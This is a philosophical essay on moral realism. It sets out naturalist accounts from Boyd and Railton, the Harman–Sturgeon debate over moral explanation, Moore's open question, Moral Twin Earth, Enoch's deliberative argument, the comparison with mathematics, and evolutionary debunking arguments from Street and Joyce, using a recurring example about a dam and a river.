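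Boyd also has to explain how people could correct their moral beliefs. They usually adjust principles and judgements about particular cases until the two fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Boyd answers the objection that this only tidies up opinions people already hold by arguing that scientists do much the same. They use theories to design instruments and interpret the readings, and then use the readings to revise the theories. The method works only if the first theories were roughly right in some useful respect. Seventeenth-century chemists could start from the correct belief that the properties of substances depend on tiny stable particles, though they were wrong about nearly everything else.

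Boyd thinks people began ethical inquiry with roughly accurate beliefs about their own needs. He thinks evolution makes this unsurprising, since it would favour creatures that can recognise what they and their companions need. Other philosophers argue that evolution gives us reason to distrust our moral beliefs. Boyd also holds that observation plays the same role in ethics as in science, and he counts as observation both observing oneself and judging other people through sympathy.

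Boyd finds these experiments in history. People could not explore their need for art until some of them had leisure to make it, and Boyd thinks they could not fully see what was morally peculiar about slavery until they had learned from the first limited democracies. He added that the first socialist societies were only beginning to provide data about equality. Most of those societies have since collapsed, and people still argue over whether equality, central planning or one-party rule caused the collapse. Boyd calls such experiments "messy", and nobody can rerun them with only one thing changed.

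### Railton on a person's good

Railton thinks we are entitled to believe in facts of some kind if they don't depend on what we think about them and if they affect us, so that experience can correct our opinions. He first looks for such facts about what is good for a particular person.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of his own body, psychology and circumstances, and flawless reasoning. We ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want to want if he were in Lonnie's position, and he chooses clear fluids. We don't ask what he wants for himself, because his needs are different. For example, he doesn't need more information, as Lonnie does.

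Something is good for Lonnie, in Railton's sense, if it satisfies an interest that Lonnie-Plus would identify in this way. Lonnie-Plus is only a device for picking out the interest. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the state of his body and how fluids affect it, and they would be good for him even if nobody ever imagined a better-informed Lonnie.

Lonnie can learn this without any such adviser. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he buys several bottles of 7-Up by chance, and by the next morning he feels much better. After a few more trips he starts to want clear drinks when he feels ill, though he may never understand why. His good helps explain this change in his wants, and explains it better than his beliefs about his good do, because believing that milk was good for him would not have cured him.

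This kind of learning depends on people feeling worse when their interests are frustrated, at least indirectly. It works well for food, less well for careers, and not at all for some other things people want. Ben wants the river to survive even if he never finds out what happens to it, and a loss he never discovers can't make him feel worse. If the river's survival is worth wanting for its own sake, Ben can't learn this the way Lonnie learned about 7-Up.

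### Railton on rightness and unrest

Railton extends the account from one person to many. He argues that an action is morally right to the extent that it would be rational from a social point of view, meaning that fully informed people would approve of it if they gave equal weight to the interests of everyone it might affect.

This requires comparing Anna's gains with Ben's losses, and the axioms of utility theory provide no rate for comparing them. Railton proposes asking fully informed people to imagine being Anna and being Ben, and to say whether satisfying Anna's interest or Ben's would matter more to them. He assumes that their answers would be fairly definite and would not vary much from person to person. Suppose full information changes nobody's wants, and everyone agrees that losing the river would matter three times as much to someone like Ben as gaining the dam would to someone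 like Anna. The dam would then be right if the town had more than three Annas for every Ben, and wrong if it had fewer. If informed people gave different answers depending on their own love of rivers, there would be no single answer about the dam.

Railton thinks societies can learn about rightness through unrest. When a society disregards a group's interests, the group tends to become dissatisfied and, if it can organise, presses others to take those interests into account. Morale and respect for authority may decline even while everyone considers the society just, and the neglected interests then help to explain why people later call it unjust.

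He compares this with explaining why a roof collapsed under snow by saying that the rafters ought to have been thicker. The "ought" is informative because builders all want roofs to stay up, and snow tests whether they have succeeded. Unrest tests social arrangements in a similar way, though much less reliably.

Railton's theory predicts that moral rules will come closest to social rationality where almost everyone has similar interests and almost anyone can harm anyone else. He thinks rules against theft, aggression and promise-breaking fit this prediction. He expects slower progress where power is very unequal, as with slavery, caste and the position of women. He also points out that people have gradually extended moral concern from the tribe to the whole species. But he admits that his history is sketchy and one-sided, and that plantation slavery in the Americas appeared late and lasted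 for centuries.

A cynic could explain the same history by saying that groups win whatever concessions they have the power to extract. The cynic's theory and Railton's differ over groups with strong interests but no power, such as young children and future generations. Railton recognises that these groups cannot mobilise, and suggests that other people come to treat the groups' interests as part of their own. That may be true, but it is a different mechanism from unrest. The historical evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that neglected interests have effects than for the claim that those effects push societies towards what is right.

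### The proton and the burning cat

Boyd and Railton both assume that moral facts help to explain what we observe. Gilbert Harman had challenged this assumption in 1977 by comparing two observations. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." You turn a corner, see some children setting fire to a cat, and think they are doing something wrong. As lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare emphasise, both observations require background beliefs, so Harman is not objecting that moral observations depend on theory.

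Harman asked what we must assume to explain each observation. The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton. It passed through the chamber and left charged particles along its path, vapour condensed on them, and light from the droplets reached her eyes. To explain your thought, we need the fire, the cat and your upbringing, which taught you to hate cruelty. Adding that the act really was wrong seems to explain nothing further. Harman concluded that the vapour trail supports the physicist's theory in a way that your reaction doesn't support a moral theory.

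Sturgeon answered with a test for whether an assumption is irrelevant to explaining an event. If it is irrelevant, the event would still have happened had the assumption been false, and we could have explained it just as well. Realists use this reasoning to claim that Hitler's depravity explains what he did. Sturgeon adds that if Hitler had not been depraved, we would not now believe that he was, so his depravity also seems relevant to explaining that belief.

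The test gives the same result for the cat. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains that Sturgeon takes the act to be wrong because it is gratuitously cruel. For it not to be wrong, the children would have to be doing something else, such as petting the cat, and then you would not have thought it wrong. Sturgeon also used the case of Midshipman Woodworth, who was supposed to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, a group of settlers trapped by snow in the Sierra Nevada. A historian explained that Woodworth failed because he was no good. We often explain behaviour by character, and we don't normally think the moral part of the explanation is irrelevant.

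Harman seems to be asking instead whether you would still judge burning the cat wrong if the fire and the cat were exactly as they are but burning it were not wrong. Sturgeon agrees that you would, but says that we are now imagining that our moral theory is false, and that physics does no better when we imagine the same of it. Suppose the vapour trail and the physicist's training stay as they are, but her theory is false and there are no protons. She would still have thought, "There goes a proton." Sturgeon asks why the parallel point about the cat should make wrongness doubtful if this doesn't make protons doubtful.

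Harman replied that Sturgeon's test is too easy to pass. Even someone who thinks that wrongness always accompanies certain natural facts but never causes anything would agree that if the act had not been wrong, the natural facts would have been different and so would your reaction. Similarly, if the barometer had not fallen this morning, there would probably have been no storm this afternoon, but a drop in air pressure caused both. Harman wanted to know how an act's wrongness could affect what an observer thinks, as we know how a proton affects a cloud chamber. He could say that Hitler's hatreds, beliefs and ambitions fully explain what Hitler did, without the further claim that they were depraved.

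Cornell realists reply that Hitler's depravity consisted in his hatreds and ambitions, so it had whatever effects they had. Brink holds that natural facts constitute moral ones, much as particles constitute a table. Physicists could in principle explain why a cup on the table doesn't fall to the floor by describing only the particles, but nobody concludes that the table does nothing to hold the cup up.

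Moral explanations might be better than more detailed ones. If a square peg won't go through a round hole, its shape explains this better than a list of its molecules, because any other square peg of that size would also get stuck. *Moral Explanations* gives the example of a historian who says that the injustice of slavery contributed to its demise. If feudal estates, colonies and factory towns all became unstable because they were unjust, "injustice" would pick out a pattern that a separate account of each would miss. A critic can answer that "disregarding people's interests" picks out the same pattern without any moral vocabulary. The naturalist will reply that injustice is the disregard of people's interests. The two sides may then agree about every cause and disagree only about whether some of those causes are moral facts.

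Harman's standard for evidence may also be too strict, because one thing can be evidence for another without being explained by it. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm that hasn't started yet. Your reaction to the cat could likewise be evidence of wrongness even if wrongness has no effects, provided the two are correlated.

Suppose you are waiting around the corner, and you think there is a 0.1 chance that the children are torturing an animal. Your friend looks and shouts, "That's wrong!" The probability that she would shout this is 0.9 if they are torturing one and 0.02 if they aren't. The likelihood ratio is 45, so your odds go from 1:9 to 5:1, and your credence rises to about 0.83. If you already believe that such cruelty is wrong, her shout makes it much more probable that the children are doing wrong.

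But everything you learned was about what the children were doing. Someone who saw nothing wrong with cruelty would have learned the same from the shout. Once you and that person look around the corner and see the fire, you disagree only about whether cruelty is wrong. Your friend's horror can't settle that, just as Ben's grief at the drained valley couldn't settle the worth of rivers. We trust barometers because people have observed both barometers and storms, but nobody has observed cruelty and wrongness separately and found that they go together.

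Sturgeon can point out that nobody has observed protons apart from physical theory either. Physicists test the theory as a whole, including the parts that connect protons with vapour trails, and Boyd wants to test moral theories in the same way. The comparison is fair, but physicists who stopped believing in protons would have to change their predictions about cloud chambers. A person who stopped believing that cruelty is wrong could keep every prediction about fires, cats and the people who watch them. To get different predictions, the naturalist has to identify wrongness with some natural property that has effects, and then we need a reason to accept that the two are identical.

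### Moore's open question

The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that goodness is not a natural property. *The Many Moral Realisms* (2014) presents a version of his argument against the hedonist who says that an action's goodness simply is its pleasantness. We can agree that an action is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. If "good" meant "pleasant", we would be asking whether a pleasant action is pleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* extends the argument to any natural property, such as doing the most for human welfare, since we can grant that an action has the property and still wonder whether the action is good.

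*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* contrasts this with the question of whether a bachelor is an unmarried man, to which any competent English speaker will answer yes. The paper separates two steps in Moore's argument. Moore first argues that no definition of "good" in natural terms is true by virtue of meaning, because a competent speaker can always question it. He then concludes that goodness can't be a natural property.

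The Cornell realists reject the second step. In 1700, a competent speaker could have understood the word "water" and still doubted that water was made of hydrogen and oxygen. Water was H2O even though the question was open. Chemists discovered this by studying water, and reflecting on the word could not have revealed it. Boyd thinks that people could similarly discover that goodness is the cluster of human goods. It would still make sense to ask whether the cluster is really good, but that would show only that "good" and "the cluster" have different meanings.

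Moore's first step isn't secure either, because a correct definition can surprise people, as a precise definition of a continuous function often surprises students when they first see it. Railton instead offers his definitions as reforms, which we should accept if they preserve enough of what we use moral words for and help us build good theories. He admits nobody can close Moore's question by proof, but he thinks it can become less troubling.

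The comparison with water shows that goodness could be a natural property even though the question stays open, but it doesn't show which property. People used "water" for whatever stuff was in the rivers and fell as rain, so once chemists found out what that stuff was made of, there was little left to dispute. Moral inquirers may not have a similarly settled use of "good" to start from. If Ben learned that preserving the river did nothing for the cluster of human goods, he could reasonably say that he had learned something about human goods, and that rivers were good anyway. He would not be making the same mistake as someone who admits that a glass contains H2O but denies that it contains water.

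### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons turned this difference into an argument against Boyd in a series of papers beginning in the early 1990s, adapting an example from Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. When its inhabitants say "water", they mean XYZ. If one of them visited us and said "Water is XYZ," we would not need to argue, because once we knew the chemistry we would realise that the visitor's word referred to a different substance.

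Horgan and Timmons asked us to imagine a Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use "good" and "right" as we do, to decide how to act and to praise and criticise each other. But the consequences of actions regulate our use of these words, while rules about duty regulate theirs, perhaps because they feel guilt more strongly than we do and sympathy less. If a word refers to whatever regulates its use, "right" refers to different properties on the two planets. When we say that breaking a promise to save a life is right and they say it isn't, both statements could be true, and we wouldn't be disagreeing. Horgan and Timmons think we plainly would be disagreeing about what is right, so a causal theory of reference that works for "water" doesn't work for "right".

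The same difficulty can arise without another planet. Suppose Anna grew up in a town where human needs regulated the use of "good", while Ben grew up in a remote valley where the condition of the land and water did. Both use the word to decide how to vote on a dam. On a simple causal theory, Anna's claim that "The dam would be good" and Ben's reply, "No, it wouldn't," are both true. Moral facts would then depend on the history of each community's language, and this kind of realism would come close to the 2008 commenter's view that there is no common standard.

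Naturalists have several replies. One is to accept that the two communities refer to different things and say that we sense a disagreement because their attitudes conflict, as those of the union and the company do in Stevenson's example about wages. Anna wants the dam and Ben doesn't, whatever their words refer to. This is coherent, but an expressivist will ask why we shouldn't explain ordinary moral disagreements the same way, without any moral facts.

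Boyd's essay suggests another answer. He says we recognise moral words in foreign languages by their role in discussions of human goods and harms. So if human well-being had no influence on how a community used a word, we should not translate it as "good". That may be right for a people who used the word only for sacred places. It is harder to accept for Ben's valley, where people use their word to settle what everyone should do and a translator would have no better English word for it than "good".

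Brink (2001) proposed that people who use moral words intend to refer to whatever properties really justify actions and characters to other people. If both communities have this intention, they are talking about the same thing, which restores the disagreement and means at least one of them is wrong. But the proposal also relies more heavily on the idea of justifying something to other people, which itself seems to be a moral idea. The naturalist therefore still has to say which natural property justifies actions and characters, and why it is the same one for both communities.

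A naturalist can also doubt the intuition, because most of us have firm views about disagreements with our neighbours but little experience of disagreements with creatures whose psychology differs from ours. But the intuition about "water" on Twin Earth is part of the evidence for causal theories of reference, so naturalists who rely on it need a reason to dismiss the corresponding one about "right".

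### What the naturalist can offer Ben

Suppose the naturalists can answer all these objections, and researchers convince Ben that building the dam is right, in Boyd's sense or Railton's. He may accept this and still assign −15 to the loss of the river.

Boyd accepts that there could be nonhuman thinkers who understood all the facts about moral goodness but were indifferent to them when choosing what to do, and that even a human being could be like this. For most people, he thinks, sympathy links understanding these facts to caring about them. We learn how others are doing largely by imagining ourselves in their place, and when we do, their suffering distresses us. Someone indifferent to moral facts is therefore likely to be bad at detecting them, although Boyd admits that some sociopaths and con artists may understand other people without sympathy.

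This bears on people who care for nobody, and Ben is not one of them. He may sympathise fully with families who would lose their homes in a flood, and perceive their needs as accurately as Anna does, while caring even more about the river. His sympathy gives him some motive to support the dam, but it isn't his strongest motive.

Naturalists disagree about whether Ben has a reason to vote for the dam. Brink thinks a person can recognise what morality requires without being moved by it, but he also denies that people's reasons must depend on their desires. Brink can therefore say that Ben has a reason to support the dam whether or not Ben is moved to. He must then explain what makes this true, and Mackie would ask whether a natural fact could make it true.

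Railton ties reasons more closely to what a person wants or would want with full information. He describes a knave who accepts that his own conduct is unjust and asks, "But what is that to me?" The knave understands justice and believes in it, as he believes in wealth and power, but he may have no reason to be just. Railton compares morality with logic. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, but someone may have no reason to spend years looking for contradictions in his beliefs if the only ones concern old acquaintances he will never meet again. His beliefs are still inconsistent even if he has no reason to correct them, just as the knave's conduct is still wrong even if he has no reason to change it.

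Railton's account of a person's good gives Ben a reason to listen to evidence. If Ben learned that a fully informed version of himself would want him to care less about the river, he would probably come to doubt his present values somewhat, since most people do not want to hold values they would give up if they knew more. Railton treats this as a fact about human psychology, not a requirement of logic. He also allows that people with different constitutions and circumstances may have different intrinsic interests, so a fully informed Ben might still endorse the −15.

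In that case, Railton recommends changing the way we live so that people's actual aims more often give them reason to do what is right. He would not try to prove to Ben that reason requires him to support the dam. The town might instead build a flood wall set back from the banks, which Ben could vote for without changing what he wants.

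## The case that reflection reveals moral facts

Boyd and Railton looked for moral facts among the causes of things we can observe, such as unrest and recovery from illness. Non-naturalist realists think moral facts don't cause anything, so no observation could detect them, and we learn about them by careful thought. The best-known recent defenders of this view are Derek Parfit, T. M. Scanlon, Russ Shafer-Landau and David Enoch. They could agree with the 2008 commenter that we can't find out about morality the way we find out the colour of the sky, but they would deny that this counts against moral realism. People discovered by thinking, rather than by observation, that there is no largest prime number.

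### Mistaken ends

Parfit, a British philosopher, thought that a person with no false beliefs could still have mistaken ends. He imagined a man who cares about future pain as most people do, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild headache next Wednesday, although he knows the agony will hurt as much as on any other day. Hume would find neither of his two kinds of error in this preference, but Parfit thought the man was plainly irrational, because the day of the week makes no difference to how much reason we have to avoid agony.

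A Humean can reply that the man does mind the pain once Tuesday comes, so his only fault may be that his wants at different times conflict. The example also depends on a preference that nobody has, whereas many thoughtful people share Ben's love of rivers. Even if the man is mistaken about Tuesdays, it doesn't follow that Ben is mistaken about the dam.

Scanlon, an American philosopher, starts from the idea of a reason, a fact that counts in favour of doing something. He thinks each field has its own standards for deciding what is true. Mathematicians work out whether there is a prime number between 24 and 28 without asking a physicist whether numbers exist, and in his view moral reasoning can settle moral questions in the same way. Astrologers have standards too, but their claims about events conflict with what other fields have established. That conflict rules out astrology, but the same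 test can't rule out a consistent moral code that protects rivers at any cost, or one that ignores them, because neither code predicts anything.

Shafer-Landau holds that some moral principles are self-evident, meaning that anyone who understands one and considers it carefully is justified in believing it. A plausible example is that tormenting someone for fun is wrong. A self-evident principle need not be obvious to everyone, so disagreement doesn't refute his view. But if Anna and Ben find opposite principles self-evident, neither can use that to show that the other is wrong.

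### Enoch's argument from deliberation

Enoch (2013), in *Taking morality seriously*, defends what he calls robust realism, the view that there are objective truths about what we should do and that we can't reduce them to natural facts. Examples of such truths are that we should care about our future well-being and should not humiliate other people. One of his arguments is that the alternatives have bad moral consequences. If Anna wants to see a film and Ben wants to play tennis, they should give both preferences equal weight, and perhaps toss a coin. If moral disagreements were only conflicts of preference, it seems we should settle them the same way, but nobody should toss a coin over a plan to kill people needlessly. A subjectivist can answer that people also care about not tossing a coin over lives.

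Enoch's other main argument, in *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, is that we can't do without moral facts when we deliberate about how to act. Harman had demanded that moral facts help to explain what we observe, and Enoch accepts that they don't. Physicists believe in electrons because their best explanations include them. Enoch thinks this justifies the belief because we can't rationally give up trying to explain the world, and we can't explain it without relying on our best explanations. He thinks deliberation justifies belief in moral facts in a similar way.

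McPherson and Plunkett, in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, reconstruct the argument in detail. In simplified form, it runs:

1. If we can't rationally abandon a project, and some way of forming beliefs is indispensable to it, then we are justified in forming beliefs that way.
2. We can't rationally abandon the project of deliberating about what to do.
3. Relying on the commitments we make in deliberation is indispensable to deliberating.
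4. When we deliberate, we commit ourselves to truths about what to do that don't depend on our attitudes.
5. So we are justified in believing in such truths, unless we find a strong reason not to.

Enoch calls something indispensable to a project if giving it up would undermine our reasons for pursuing the project at all. Being necessary is not enough. Scientists need sleep, for example, but sleep only enables them to work.

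Enoch supports step 4 by contrasting deliberating with merely picking, as someone might between two identical tins of soup. Suppose Ben begins to waver and lies awake wondering how to vote. He is deliberating and trying to get something right. If he became convinced that there was nothing to get right, he might as well stop deliberating.

But Ben might be trying to find out what he cares about most. The fish farm showed that he can be wrong about that, so he would have something to get right even if no truth about rivers existed independently of him. McPherson and Plunkett also find it especially doubtful that deliberation requires a belief in robust realism.

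Their main objection is to step 1. They imagine Hallie, who believes that she sounds like the singer of the rock band Journey when she sings in the shower, though her friends have told her otherwise. A demon then threatens to torture every sentient being if she ever gives up the belief. Hallie now has an excellent reason to keep it, but no more evidence than before that it is true. Our need to deliberate could likewise give us a practical reason to believe in moral truths without making it more probable that they exist.

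Enoch can ask why our need to explain things should be a better guide than our need to deliberate, since nothing guarantees that the universe is explicable. One answer is that an explanation in terms of electrons is correct only if electrons exist, whereas Ben needs to assume that there is a right answer in order to deliberate, but can deliberate perfectly well even if that assumption is false. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, also finds a difference that would let us accept the argument for electrons and reject Enoch's. Physicists can also test a theory about electrons by checking predictions that could fail, and deliberation involves no comparable test.

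Someone who denies that there are any normative facts can object even earlier, at step 1. That step concerns what we are justified in believing, which Enoch treats as a normative fact. *Robust Metanormative Realism*, a thesis that defends Enoch's view, concedes that the argument begs the question against such a person.

### Reflective equilibrium

If there are moral truths of this kind, we still need a way to discover them. Non-naturalists mostly use reflective equilibrium, which the American philosopher John Rawls named and popularized. Boyd used it too, but he expected observation to correct the results. Non-naturalists depend more heavily on intuitions, which are claims that seem true when we think about them, even though we haven't inferred them from anything else.

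A person starts with the moral judgements she makes when she is calm, knows the relevant facts and has nothing to gain from the answer. When one of her principles conflicts with a judgement, she gives up whichever she finds less credible. She should also consider principles she doesn't yet hold, in case one of them does better.

Suppose Anna believes that nothing matters except how it affects people and animals. In 1973, the philosopher Richard Routley described a case that challenges this principle, in which the last human alive destroys every living thing he can. We can adapt the case so that he poisons a river valley in which no creature can feel anything, and dies soon afterwards. Nobody is worse off, so on Anna's principle he does nothing wrong. If his act still seems wrong to her, she has to reject the principle or explain the intuition away.

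### When an intuition is evidence

Like any other evidence, an intuition supports a moral claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose Anna starts with a credence of 0.2 that a river's survival is good in itself. She thinks the probability that poisoning the valley would seem wrong to her is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, because she might just dislike people who enjoy destroying things. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.5, and her credence rises to about 0.27.

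She can improve the test by replacing the vandal with an earthquake that buries the valley after everyone has died. If that still seems bad to her, her dislike of vandals can't be the reason. Suppose that, given her earlier reaction, the new one has a probability of 0.8 if rivers are good in themselves and 0.2 if they aren't. The likelihood ratio is 4, which raises her credence that rivers are good in themselves to 0.6. Philosophers often vary cases in this way, as experimenters change one condition at a time.

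Other people's intuitions add less evidence than you would expect from their number. If ten neighbours shared Anna's reaction, and their reactions were independent with a likelihood ratio of 2 each, together they would multiply her odds by 1,024. But if they all learned the reaction from the same nature documentaries, the ten reactions might provide no more evidence than one.

Non-naturalists usually hold that basic moral truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been otherwise. Anna can still ask how probable an intuition would be if one of them were false, because she doesn't know which moral claims are true, and her probabilities express that uncertainty. Someone can likewise be unsure whether 2,021 is prime before working out that it is 43 times 47, even though the answer could not have been different. Standard Bayesian theory has trouble representing uncertainty about arithmetic,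 because it assumes that agents are certain of every logical truth. The moral claims Anna is considering are not logical truths, so that assumption doesn't rule out uncertainty about them.

The harder problem is where Anna's likelihoods come from. A mathematician's hunches are evidence because she can count how many she later proved, but nobody can check moral intuitions against a list of correct answers. Anna could instead assign a probability, r, to the hypothesis that her moral intuitions are reliable. Suppose reliable intuitions endorse 90 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, while unreliable intuitions endorse half of each. If she starts with a credence of 0.5 in a moral claim and it then seems true to her, her updated credence depends on r.

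| r | Probability of the intuition if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The non-naturalist needs a reason to set r well above 0, and mathematics seems to offer one, because there too we trust our judgement about things that have no effect on us.

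### The comparison with mathematics

G. E. Moore compared people who make moral mistakes to a man who gets a sum wrong, though he thought it much harder to persuade people of their mistakes in ethics. Clarke-Doane (2024) defends part of this comparison in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, arguing that our mathematical beliefs are no more self-evident or provable than our moral beliefs. Mathematicians prove theorems from axioms, some of which they have to take for granted. The axiom of choice, for example, implies that we can pick one member from each of infinitely many non-empty sets even without a rule for picking, and someone can reject it without contradicting herself.

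Harman thought mathematics had an advantage over morality because scientists use mathematics to explain their observations but never seem to need moral principles. In *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, Clarke-Doane replies that this contrast concerns whether our beliefs are justified, which is a separate question from why they are reliable. Even if physics gives us evidence for mathematics, numbers have no effect on our brains, so it remains puzzling that our beliefs about them tend to be true. If this puzzle doesn't make us doubt arithmetic, the non-naturalist can ask why it should make us doubt morality.

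However, Clarke-Doane also argues in *Objectivity and Evaluation* that the comparison fails. The parallel postulate says that if two lines cross a third, and the angles they make on one side add up to less than 180 degrees, the two lines will eventually meet. This is true in Euclidean geometry and false in hyperbolic geometry. One answer is right for physical space, but in pure mathematics we only have to say which kind of line we mean.

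Clarke-Doane thinks much more of mathematics may be like this. Perhaps some sets satisfy the axiom of choice and other set-like objects don't. People who adopted different axioms would then have true beliefs about different objects. This would largely solve the puzzle about reliability, because it would be hard to choose consistent axioms that described nothing.

Treating morality the same way has the strange result that people can agree on all the moral facts without settling what to do. Suppose there are facts about what we ought to do and also about what we ought* to do, where "ought*" stands for a different but equally real property. The town ought to build the dam, but it ought* to leave the river alone. Geometers can study both kinds of line, but the town can't both build the dam and leave the river alone. Even if Anna and Ben agree about both facts, the town must still decide whether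 to do what it ought or what it ought* to do.

They can't settle this by asking which is the genuine "ought", because "ought", as we use the word, trivially refers to what we ought to do. Asking whether they ought to follow "ought" doesn't help either, because they can also ask whether they ought* to. Clarke-Doane concludes that the remaining question is what to do, which is not a question about any fact, even a normative one. People answer it by making a decision, not by forming a belief.

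Enoch could reply that "ought*" corresponds to nothing with authority over us, and that there is a single set of moral truths. Moral questions would then have unique answers, but the puzzle about reliability would return, since many consistent moral codes would be false and we could not identify them by checking for consistency. The realist therefore has to choose between moral knowledge that comes easily but doesn't settle what to do and moral truths that would settle it but are hard to know. *The Normative Pluriverse* criticises how Clarke-Doane presents his challenge, but offers an improved version against an important form of normative realism. Gill, in *Morality is not like mathematics*, rejects the comparison more broadly, arguing that neither its early modern nor its contemporary defenders have established the important similarities.

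### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The 2008 commenter was uneasy because human values came from a process that we see as evil. But such a process can still produce true beliefs, just as a cruel teacher can teach correct arithmetic. Its origin would matter more if the process had no tendency to produce true beliefs. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that realists about value can't plausibly explain why evolution would have had any such tendency. Shafer-Landau observes in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge* that Street's target is broader than moral realism. It includes any claim that something is worth wanting regardless of our attitudes to it, so it covers such claims about rivers.

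Street begins with judgements that people in most cultures share, such as that we have reason to do what helps us survive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay kindness. We would expect natural selection to favour creatures who felt this way. A creature that took the danger of an act as a reason to do it would soon get itself killed, and its outlook would die out. Street thinks our ancestors inherited basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a response, rather than full moral judgements. Chimpanzees seem to share these tendencies, and she thinks they strongly influenced the judgements people later formed by reflection and argument.

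We would probably have different values if we had had different ancestors. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova quotes Darwin's speculation that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Street admits that the details of such histories are speculative, and argues for what follows if their outline is right.

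She then asks the realist how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent truths about value. If the realist says they are unrelated, then evolution has pushed our values around the way wind and tide push an unsteered boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. So many sets of values are possible that we would need extraordinary luck to have ended up with the true one. In that case, we should conclude that most of our evaluative beliefs are probably false.

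The realist may answer that reflecting on our values can correct for evolution's influence. Street agrees that reflection has changed what people value, but points out that it always tests some evaluative judgements against others, as in reflective equilibrium. If evolution distorted all the judgements we started with, we are correcting distorted judgements with other distorted judgements. Anna can compare her feelings about the vandal with her feelings about the earthquake, but if r is 0, neither is evidence about the value of rivers.

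If the realist instead says there is a relation, the obvious proposal is that our ancestors survived because they could recognise evaluative truths. Parfit suggested that natural selection may have favoured our ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured speed in cheetahs. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one. Her "adaptive link account" holds that evaluative judgements helped our ancestors because they linked situations to useful behaviour, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who believed they should care for their children usually did so, and left more descendants, whether or not the belief was true.

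Street gives three reasons to prefer the adaptive link account:

- It is simpler, because it doesn't require any independent evaluative truths.
- It is clearer. We can see why it helps to recognise a fire or a predator, but an irreducible moral truth can't burn or eat anyone.
- It explains more. People tend to favour members of their own group over outsiders, which makes evolutionary sense, although many of us have come to think that being an outsider is no reason for worse treatment. A theory on which we evolved to recognise the truth doesn't explain that tendency.

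Naturalists may hope to escape Street's argument, because if moral facts are facts about human needs, recognising them clearly did help our ancestors. Street replies that naturalists use their evaluative judgements to decide which natural facts are the moral ones, and evolution influenced those judgements too. Railton's account of a person's good avoids her argument, but only because she classifies it as antirealist. On his account, what is good for someone depends on what that person would want with full information. Street concludes that evaluative truths depend on our attitudes.

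### Joyce's version

Evolution leads the philosopher Richard Joyce to a different conclusion. Clarke-Doane's *Debunking Arguments* quotes his claim that a well-supported explanation of our moral beliefs could leave them unjustified if it nowhere assumes that they are true. Joyce doesn't infer that the beliefs are false, but he thinks such an explanation would remove any presumption in their favour, so we would need new evidence before relying on them again.

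Street argues against realism about value, while Joyce argues against our confidence in moral beliefs. Clarke-Doane thinks debunking arguments more naturally support a conclusion like Joyce's. If a man tells us about a new species of bird and we then learn that he is a pathological liar, we stop believing in the species, but we don't conclude that facts about birds depend on what we think. Street can reply that we are much surer that some evaluative beliefs are true than we are that realism is true, so if realism implies that most evaluative beliefs are probably false, we should give up realism.

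Joyce did not want his argument to undermine arithmetic. He thought we couldn't explain why believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors without assuming that the belief is true. Someone who sees one lion to the left and another to the right, and thinks that 1 + 1 = 0, may walk out from behind a bush and get eaten. Clarke-Doane replies that the danger comes from a fact about lions. If there is exactly one lion on the left and exactly one on the right, and they are different lions, then there are two lions. We can state this in logic without mentioning numbers. The explanation therefore doesn't need the claim that numbers exist and stand in certain relations, so mathematical realism is as exposed to Joyce's argument as moral realism.

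### Third-factor replies

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, tries to explain how evolution could have brought our beliefs close to the moral truth even though neither had any effect on the other. Two clocks can show the same time without affecting each other if one clockmaker set both. Enoch looks for some third factor that similarly links moral truths with our beliefs, and finds it in the goodness of survival. His explanation has five steps:

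1. Survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good.
2. Natural selection favoured creatures whose evaluative beliefs helped them survive and reproduce.
3. It therefore tended to produce creatures who valued things that promote survival.
4. Given step 1, many of those things really are at least somewhat good.
5. So natural selection tended to push our evaluative beliefs towards the truth, and reflection can now improve on what it gave us.

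Enoch can accept Street's adaptive link account in full, because he doesn't say that our ancestors survived by recognising moral truths. But the match he explains is rough. Natural selection favours whatever spreads a creature's own genes, often at the expense of others, while step 1 gives no special importance to one's own descendants. The explanation also gives Ben little reason to trust his feeling that the river matters for its own sake, because that feeling may have had nothing to do with survival.

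Street objects that any such reply is trivially question-begging, because step 1 is one of the beliefs in doubt. *Moral Lottery* (2011) quotes her comparison with a woman who believes she has won a lottery only because she entered it. Many consistent systems of values are possible, and the realist says that ours is among the winners because it is true. Parfit answered the debunkers in much this way, insisting that pain is bad and that we do have strong reasons to promote our survival. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested that we might count ourselves lucky that our adaptive beliefs are also true. Vavova criticises Street but finds this sort of reply suspicious. She compares it to a dogmatist who ignores any evidence against his belief because he knows it is true.

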